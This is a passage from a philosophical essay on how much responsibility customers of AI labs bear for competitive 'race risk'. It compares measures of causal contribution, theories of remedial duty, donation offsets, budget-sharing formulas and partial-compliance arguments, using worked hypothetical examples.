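In a 5–4 vote, any member of the majority could change the outcome by switching sides, so *N* is 0 and the degree is 1. In a 9–0 vote, four others would have to switch first, so *N* is 4 and the degree is 1/5.

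The table compares the responsibility that each shooter bears under these approaches.

| | Equal shares | Zimmerman | Kaiserman | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shooter | 1 | Full | Full | 1 |
| Two shooters, either bullet enough | ½ | Full | Full | ½ |
| Two shooters, both bullets needed | ½ | Full | Partial | 1 |

Kaiserman's measure and Chockler and Halpern's give different results in both cases with two shooters. When the second bullet is unnecessary, the first shooter is fully responsible on Kaiserman's measure but only partly responsible on Chockler and Halpern's. When it takes both bullets to kill the victim, each shooter is partly responsible on Kaiserman's measure and fully responsible on Chockler and Halpern's.

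Sara Bernstein has drawn attention to the luck involved when a person's contribution depends on facts like how tough the victim is. Kaiserman's account has the awkward result that a shooter whose victim happened to need two bullets would be less responsible than a shooter with the same gun and aim whose victim needed only one, even if the first shooter had no idea. Similarly, a buyer would be less responsible if a lender secretly required two large contracts instead of one before financing a training run. Kaiserman's account also needs to distinguish causes from background conditions, such as the absence of a protective vest, and it isn't obvious whether the other customers' money is a cause alongside the insurer's or part of the background.

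Chockler and Halpern's measure gives everyone on the winning side of a 100–99 vote a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as a person who decides alone. One customer's departure would slow Lab A only after 500 others had left, so each of the 5,000 customers has a degree of 1/501, about ten times its share of the spending. These degrees add up to about ten rather than one, so the measure can't be used to divide a total.

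In their 2009 account, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees assign each act a share of the cause. They count how often each act is a necessary member of a group of acts that would have been enough for the outcome. Suppose a lender will finance new servers for Lab A if customers commit at least $55 million. A bank and a retailer each commit $45 million, and an insurer commits $10 million. Any two commitments are enough, so each customer is necessary in two groups and gets a third of the total. Allocating shares by spending would give the insurer 10%.

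If the lender's threshold had been $95 million, it would have needed all three commitments, because the bank's and the retailer's total only $90 million. Each customer would again get a third. At a threshold of $60 million, the lender would need only the bank's and the retailer's commitments, and the insurer's share would fall to zero. The insurer pays $10 million in every case, so its share depends on a figure that perhaps only the lender knows. With thousands of small customers and no large ones, the count would probably give each customer a share closer to its share of the spending.

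Even a perfect measure of causal contribution wouldn't measure blame. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from a hundred people towards one has caused a death, but most people would praise the decision. Similarly, a hospital that uses Lab A's model to find cancers earlier could add as much to race risk as the insurer and have a far better justification.

### When everyone else spends more

Suppose all the other customers in the three-lab market double their spending while the insurer's bill stays at $10 million. The insurer's share of spending halves, but the risk allotted to it doesn't necessarily fall, because the total risk may have grown.

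If the elasticity of risk, *e*, stays constant, doubling revenue gives:

> new allotment ÷ old allotment = 2^(e − 1)

| How race risk responds to revenue | New race risk | Insurer's new allotment |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't change | 1 point | 0.5 in a million |
| It grows as the square root | 1.41 points | 0.71 in a million |
| It grows in proportion | 2 points | 1 in a million |
| It grows as the square | 4 points | 2 in a million |

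If risk is proportional to revenue, the insurer's share halves while the risk doubles, so its allotment stays at one in a million. A buyer that reports only its percentage would seem to have improved, so it should report its allotment as well. If risk grows more slowly than revenue, the allotment falls too. A smaller allotment may be reasonable when dividing a bill, since more customers can pay it. But the insurer knows what it knew before and has made the same choice, so it's hard to see why it deserves less blame.

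The insurer could even reduce its share by promoting the lab. If it persuades 99 other insurers to spend $10 million each, Lab A's revenue rises by $990 million and the insurer's share falls from 0.02% to 0.0196%. Most critics would think the promotion made the insurer more responsible for Lab A's growth.

Another test for measures like this comes from Parfit's 1988 draft, in which many people can each add a pint of water to a cart for wounded men in a desert. When one helper arrives, the cart already holds some water, which might have come from other helpers or from rain. Parfit asks how the water's source could affect whether the helper should add a pint. Suppose half of Lab A's $50 billion came from a government grant instead of from customers. If the lab's behaviour and its part of the risk stayed the same, the insurer's $10 million would have the same effect as before. But customer revenue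 would be only $25 billion, so the spending formula would double the insurer's allotment to two in a million. A measure of blame shouldn't depend on whether the rest of the money came from other buyers.

### What an invoice leaves out

How much we blame people usually depends on what they knew. Suppose a regulator publishes evidence that Lab A skipped a safety test. A company that reads the report and then renews its contract is more open to criticism than one that signed a year before the report came out, even if they pay the same amount.

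Blame also depends on a buyer's alternatives. A clinic may be able to use only the model built into its medical records software, while the insurer could draft its letters with another lab's model, or without AI. The clinic's payment funds the race as effectively as the insurer's, but the clinic would have to give up much more to stop paying.

Spending is a better guide to how much a buyer benefits, because a company that pays $10 million presumably expects to gain at least that much. It doesn't show how much more, since one such buyer might save $11 million with the model and another $50 million. Large spenders also tend to have more lawyers, more choice of suppliers and easier access to a lab's managers, so spending is a rough proxy for knowledge, alternatives and influence. The proxy fails when buyers who spend the same amount differ in these respects.

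The political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed considerations that help describe such differences. She wrote about injustices such as sweatshop labour, to which millions of shoppers contribute without breaking any rule. She thought that asking whom to blame was often the wrong approach in these cases, and preferred to ask what each person connected to the injustice should do about it, given their power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

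Suppose two insurers each pay Lab A $10 million a year to draft letters, and the second also sells Lab A its liability insurance. The second insurer has much more power to influence how the lab behaves, because it can inspect the lab's safety procedures before offering cover and refuse to renew the policy unless the lab tests its models for longer. If these measures lowered Lab A's half a percentage point of race risk by 1%, the reduction would be 50 in a million, or fifty times either insurer's allotment.

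Both insurers are privileged in Young's sense, because they benefit from the present arrangement and could afford to change suppliers. A small charity with a few subscriptions is less able to switch. The two insurers differ more in their interests than in their privilege. Everyone has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but the second insurer would also have to pay claims if Lab A caused a smaller disaster, so it has a commercial reason to care about testing.

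Collective ability is the capacity to act through organisations that already exist. The first insurer has little influence alone, but it may belong to a trade association. A hundred members spending $10 million each would account for $1 billion, or 2% of Lab A's revenue. The association could draft a standard contract clause for members to use when requesting safety test results. A hundred unconnected businesses spending the same total would first have to find one another. Competition law might limit joint action by the members, such as threatening a boycott.

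Young's considerations can affect what we blame someone for, although she didn't intend them as a measure of blame and they can't be multiplied together to give a corrected percentage. If the second insurer renews Lab A's policy without asking about its tests, we can criticise it for ignoring an inexpensive chance to make the lab safer. The first insurer never had that chance, although its spending share is the same.

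## What a buyer could owe because of its share

Someone can have a duty to fix a problem without being to blame for it. If a child kicks a ball through a neighbour's window, the parents usually pay for the glass even though they did nothing wrong. The political philosopher David Miller calls this remedial responsibility, meaning a special obligation, falling on some people more than others, to put a bad situation right. Even if the insurer accepts that its 0.01% share of the three labs' revenue fairly measures its causal contribution to race risk, it could still deny that this share obliges it to do anything, or that 0.01% is the right size for the obligation.

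### Who has to put things right

Climate policy usually links causing harm to fixing it through the rule that the polluter pays. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, thinks the rule is sound in general because it discourages pollution and holds people responsible for their effects on others. He also applies it to groups. If a team damages the environment, each member shares responsibility for the costs and can properly be made to pay. A lab's customers, however, are a much looser group than a team.

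Miller's fuller account, from 2007, lists six connections that can create a duty to remedy a harm: causing it, being to blame for it, being answerable for the results of one's choices even without fault, benefiting, being able to help, and belonging to the same community as the victims. He considers all six together. An invoice is evidence mainly of cause and, roughly, of benefit, so the insurer's duty could be much larger or smaller than its share of spending.

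Buyers probably differ most in their ability to help. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) gives the example of a drowning child, whom the strongest swimmer on the beach seems to have the greatest duty to save. But Miller points out that ability combines how effective someone's help would be with how much of a burden it would be to them. A cloud company that resells Lab A's models might be able to force longer safety tests, but could lose a large line of business if Lab A stopped supplying it. A university could examine the models cheaply, but couldn't delay a release.

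In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks (2002) objects that Miller's theory might not require states to remedy suffering that they caused and are to blame for. The same could happen here if ability to pay outweighed everything else, since a rich insurer would pay for the risks taken by a reckless lab with no cash. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, also thinks ability alone is too simple a test, and asks in what order companies and other parties should act, especially when the state fails to. For race risk, it seems reasonable to expect governments and labs to act before buyers do. A buyer can use this order as an excuse for waiting only while there is some prospect that governments and labs will act.

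### Matching the bill with a donation

A few subscribers have decided that they owe something. In 2023, Jeffrey Ladish expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over two years. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, he pledged $240 to GovAI, a research centre that works on AI regulation, and $240 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he credited with drawing attention to existential risks from AI. He thought OpenAI was reckless, but he found its models very useful and worried that people concerned about AI would put themselves at a disadvantage by refusing to use them.

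The usual objection to offsets is that people should donate wherever their money does the most good, even if that has nothing to do with the harm they caused. Ladish replied that a public pledge is a costly way to show that you take a problem seriously, and that this can help people coordinate. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) answers the objection for carbon emissions by arguing that we have specific duties to the people our emissions endanger, and that fulfilling even some of those duties can matter more than giving to a more effective charity.

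He didn't criticise small subscribers who gave nothing, and he thought good safety research and policy work were much more important than offsets. When someone asked why he had matched his fees exactly, he said he had no principled reason and that matching was just a Schelling point, an obvious choice people can settle on without discussing it. He also doubted that rough estimates of the harm would help much in setting the amount.

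Commenters asked whether paying OpenAI makes it more reckless. One suggested that steady income from customers might make it less reckless than relying on investors with short horizons would, in which case subscribers would have nothing to offset. This is possible, but so far growing revenue seems to have helped labs sign larger contracts for computing power rather than slow down.

Whether the charities can use the money is also uncertain. MIRI's staff told Ladish that they could use more money but weren't seriously constrained by a lack of it, whereas GovAI said it needed money to hire people. In 2024, when forum users were debating whether to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, one doubted that any donation could offset the harm of subscribing, because a large foundation already funded the best safety projects and the field seemed to lack people more than money.

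In 2025, Michael Dickens chose the same ratio as Ladish, a dollar per dollar. His model gave a mean of 87 cents per dollar, but it wasn't precise, so he rounded up and decided to give an extra $240 a year to match his Claude subscription. He was still undecided about whether offsetting makes sense, and wrote that perhaps people should follow a rule against doing harm even when they can offset it.

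A $20 subscriber can afford matching, but it would cost the insurer $10 million a year. If every customer in the three-lab market matched, AI safety organisations would receive $100 billion a year, at least a thousand times what Dickens thought they were spending.

### Dividing a budget

A spending share leads to a different sum. Suppose that governments, labs and buyers agreed to spend $10 billion a year on reducing race risk, for example on outside testing and safety research. The insurer would then owe:

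> payment = buyer's share of all labs' revenue × budget = 0.01% × $10 billion = $1 million

Every buyer would owe 10% of its AI bill, because the budget is 10% of the labs' combined revenue. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription would pay $2 a month. This is in effect a flat 10% tax on AI purchases, and labs could add it to their invoices without calculating anyone's share.

A buyer's share has to be its share of all the labs' combined revenue. If the insurer used its 0.02% share of Lab A's revenue instead, it would pay $2 million, and if customers of all three labs did the same, they would pay $30 billion in total, three times the $10 billion being divided.

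The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to estimate race risk to calculate a payment. People who disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred could still each pay 10%. But they would need to agree on the budget, and their estimates of the risk would affect how large a budget they wanted. If $10 billion removed the whole percentage point of race risk, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, the cost would be $125 per expected death avoided. A much larger budget would be easy to justify at that price, but $10 billion would be too much if it paid for research that the labs ignored.

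Somebody also has to set the budget and collect the money. Miller warns that giving each person an emissions target would create "a massive collective-action problem with no agency capable of solving it". He would have countries agree on a total, and each country would then divide its share among its citizens. He would also exempt societies where poverty is widespread and ask the others to bear equal costs per person, rather than divide climate costs by contribution. A similar rule for AI might exempt a small charity and charge a profitable insurer more than 10%.

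A flat rate gives buyers no reason to prefer a careful lab. Setting a separate rate for each lab would easily fix this, if someone can estimate each lab's part of the risk. With the Shapley shares from the three-lab example, the rate would be 6.7% at Lab A, 7.8% at Lab B and 21.7% at Lab C, and buyers would still owe $10 billion in total. All three rates would halve if the labs and their investors paid half the budget.

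The insurer's effect on the risk may be smaller than its share, so one could object that it should pay only for that effect. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey (2024) considers the same problem with flights. One passenger's decision to fly adds much less to emissions than a proportionate share of the flight's total. But if all the passengers paid only for their own effects, together they wouldn't offset the whole flight, so Berkey thinks offset programmes have good reason to charge proportionate shares.

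### Does paying make the purchase permissible?

The insurer might hope that nobody can object to its $10 million of purchases once it has paid the extra $1 million. Barry and Cullity (2021) examine this kind of reasoning by asking whether someone can make a dangerous act permissible by pairing it with another act that lowers the danger by the same amount.

In Barry and Cullity's example, a man's motorboat releases 100 units of toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death downstream. If he also runs a machine that removes 100 units, the people downstream face no more risk than if he had stayed at home, so the risk gives them no complaint against him. The removal doesn't count if they had already paid him to do it. He also can't offset his own trip by paying a neighbour to cancel an identical one. For the same reason, Barry and Cullity think that paying to remove carbon from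 the air can cancel the risk from one's own emissions, but paying others to emit less can't.

The insurer's donation is harder to compare with its purchases than carbon removal is with emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide that trees absorb is the same substance as a tonne from a jet engine, but there is no common unit for the risk that a payment to a lab adds and the risk that a researcher's salary removes. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity judge risks by the probabilities that the available evidence supports, so they don't require certainty. A donation could therefore cancel a purchase if there were good evidence that it lowered the risk by as much, on average, as the purchase raised it. Nobody has such evidence for AI, and the insurer's $1 million is a share of a budget, not an estimate of what it would take to undo its purchases.

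Most donations for AI safety also work by changing what labs do. If GovAI persuades a government to slow the labs down, that is more like stopping the neighbour's boat trip than taking toxin out of the river. Better security for hospitals would be closer to taking toxin out, because it protects patients whatever the labs do.

The donation might also come too late. Carbon offsets often take effect late, but Barry and Cullity show that this hardly matters, because emissions stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. They start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. If offsets take effect a year late, about four hours of that loss remains. AI risk could arise much sooner. If the insurer's payment adds risk evenly over ten years, and the research its donation funds takes three years to have any effect, 30% of the added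 risk remains.

The donation should also protect the people whom the purchase endangers. Someone who pollutes one river and cleans another hasn't helped the people who live along the first. This condition is easier to meet for the risk of human extinction, which threatens everyone, than for a smaller disaster. For example, a donation that protects hospitals in one country does nothing for patients elsewhere.

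Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity are too strict about preventing harm that other people would cause. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, removing 100 units costs $100, and the neighbour would cancel his trip for $50. If the boater spends his $100 on removal, both men go boating and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays the neighbour $50 to cancel and spends the other $50 on removal, it ends up with 1,050. Barry and Cullity's rule forbids the second plan, although that plan is better for everyone downstream. Berkey would require the boater to spend at least what full removal would cost, in whatever way lowers the risk most.

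This is more generous to donors, but it may not help the insurer. Berkey also thinks that if no machine could remove the toxin, the boater would have to stay at home. Nobody sells a way to remove race risk, so if buying from Lab A is wrong without an offset, it is probably still wrong with one. The $1 million could still do some good, and someone who thinks the purchase was permissible anyway can see it as a contribution toward solving a shared problem.

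On Berkey's view, the insurer also couldn't look for the cheapest offset. Carbon offsets are cheap partly because most people don't buy them, which leaves the least expensive projects available. He argues that people who offset should pay what it would cost if everybody did. Similarly, the insurer couldn't claim to have offset its purchases by funding one neglected safety project that needed $50,000.

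Critics of offsets also worry that people will treat paying for them as permission to emit. Baras (2024), in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects the idea that an average American can emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without guilt by paying only $210 for offsets. He thinks people should offset their emissions, but that avoiding emissions is better, and that offsets don't remove the duty to change how we live.

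A licence could even increase the risk. Suppose each $1 million that the insurer spends on AI adds 0.1 in a million to race risk, and paying the 10% charge removes half of this. Without the charge, an insurer worried about the race might have spent only $4 million, adding 0.4 in a million. If paying the charge makes it feel free to spend $10 million instead, it adds 0.5 in a million, even after the reduction.

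Some acts seem impossible to offset. Scott Alexander, in *Axiology, Morality, Law*, agrees with the philosopher Amanda Askell that people can offset carbon emissions but not a nuclear attack on a city. Paying for software that drafts letters is much closer to emitting carbon. A lab that knowingly releases a dangerous model would find it harder to make up for that with a donation than its customers would to make up for their spending.

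### When most buyers pay nothing

The insurer's $1 million is based on every buyer paying, but most would probably pay nothing unless someone made them. The next table shows what happens to the $10 billion budget if only some buyers take part.

| Part of the market that pays | Raised if each payer gives 10% of its bill | Insurer's payment if payers cover the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $1 million |
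| 50% | $5 billion | $2 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $100 million |

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, would limit the insurer's duty to $1 million in every row. He holds that the duty to help others belongs to everyone together, and that it is unfair to ask those who do their part to do more because others don't. The opposing view is that they have to do what others leave undone. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) points out that the people in need shouldn't suffer for others' failures either, and that those people have far more to lose.

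Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, test Murphy's view with an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and any of the ten adults on the shore could save them all. If nine adults leave, it seems wrong for the last one to save a single child and go home. Murphy allows that his rule might not apply to some special emergencies like this. But Kugelberg and Stemplowska also object that if one adult quickly saved all ten children, the other nine would have nothing left to do, so what each person owes must depend partly on what others have already done.

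Murphy's view at least sets a limit on the duty. *The limits of nonideal duties*, which partly defends that view, objects that supporters of taking up the slack tend not to say where the duty ends. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say only that the cost must be reasonable. That standard would surely excuse the insurer from paying $100 million, ten times its AI bill, but perhaps not from paying $2 million.

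The reason the insurer owes the money also matters, because Murphy's limit applies to duties to help, not to each person's own duty not to harm others. If the insurer's purchases add to the risk, paying the first $1 million is closer to repairing its own harm than to helping, and it owes that amount even if other buyers pay nothing. The argument about slack then applies only to the money other buyers have failed to pay.

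Paying when other buyers don't can also be pointless. If an independent testing agency needs $5 billion to open, contributions from 10% of the market won't create one. The insurer could instead promise to pay once pledges reach $5 billion. It would pay nothing if the others stayed out, and they would have some assurance that their money wouldn't be wasted. Miller expects countries to keep to a fair climate agreement as long as they can see others doing so, and a public list of pledges could give buyers similar assurance.

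### Using the figure without paying

A buyer that rejects all these payments could still publish its share. The insurer might report that it paid Lab A $10 million, including purchases through resellers, and that this was 0.02% of the lab's revenue. Readers could check the percentage if Lab A published its accounts, but they couldn't check the one-in-a-million allotment. The dollar amount is probably more useful than either, because it doesn't fall when other customers spend more. Readers would learn more if the insurer also disclosed whether it had asked for Lab A's safety test results.

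The figure could also help a company decide which AI contracts to examine first. Ranking them by spending is a reasonable start, but a company with estimates of each lab's risk should weight its spending by those estimates. In the three-lab example, a dollar at Lab C carried 3.25 times the risk of a dollar at Lab A, so a $4 million contract with C would rank above a $10 million contract with A. This ranking would still miss cheap contracts that matter for other reasons, such as OpenAI's $1 deals with federal agencies.

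Finally, buyers whose share is small enough could owe nothing. One way to set the cutoff is by expected harm. Barry and Cullity suggest that four hours of lost life, spread over a lifetime of emitting and offsetting, may be small enough for convenience or enjoyment to justify. They compare this with driving, which they estimate takes 80 hours of life from young American pedestrians per 50-year driving career.

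This approach doesn't work for AI. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, and each lost 40 years of life, the $20 subscriber's share of one in 42 billion would equal nearly eight years of lost life. If it killed 100 people, that share would equal three seconds. People could therefore use the same test to exempt every subscriber or none, depending on which catastrophe they had in mind.

A threshold based on administrative costs would be easier to defend. Suppose a company spends $5,000 in staff time reviewing an AI supplier and arranging a payment. At a 10% rate, a company with a $50,000 AI bill would owe $5,000. With a smaller bill, the paperwork would cost more than the payment. If exempt buyers made up 20% of the market, the rest would have to pay 12.5% instead of 10% to raise the full $10 billion. The rule would also have to count companies under common control as one buyer, or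 the insurer could split its $10 million among 201 subsidiaries and owe nothing.
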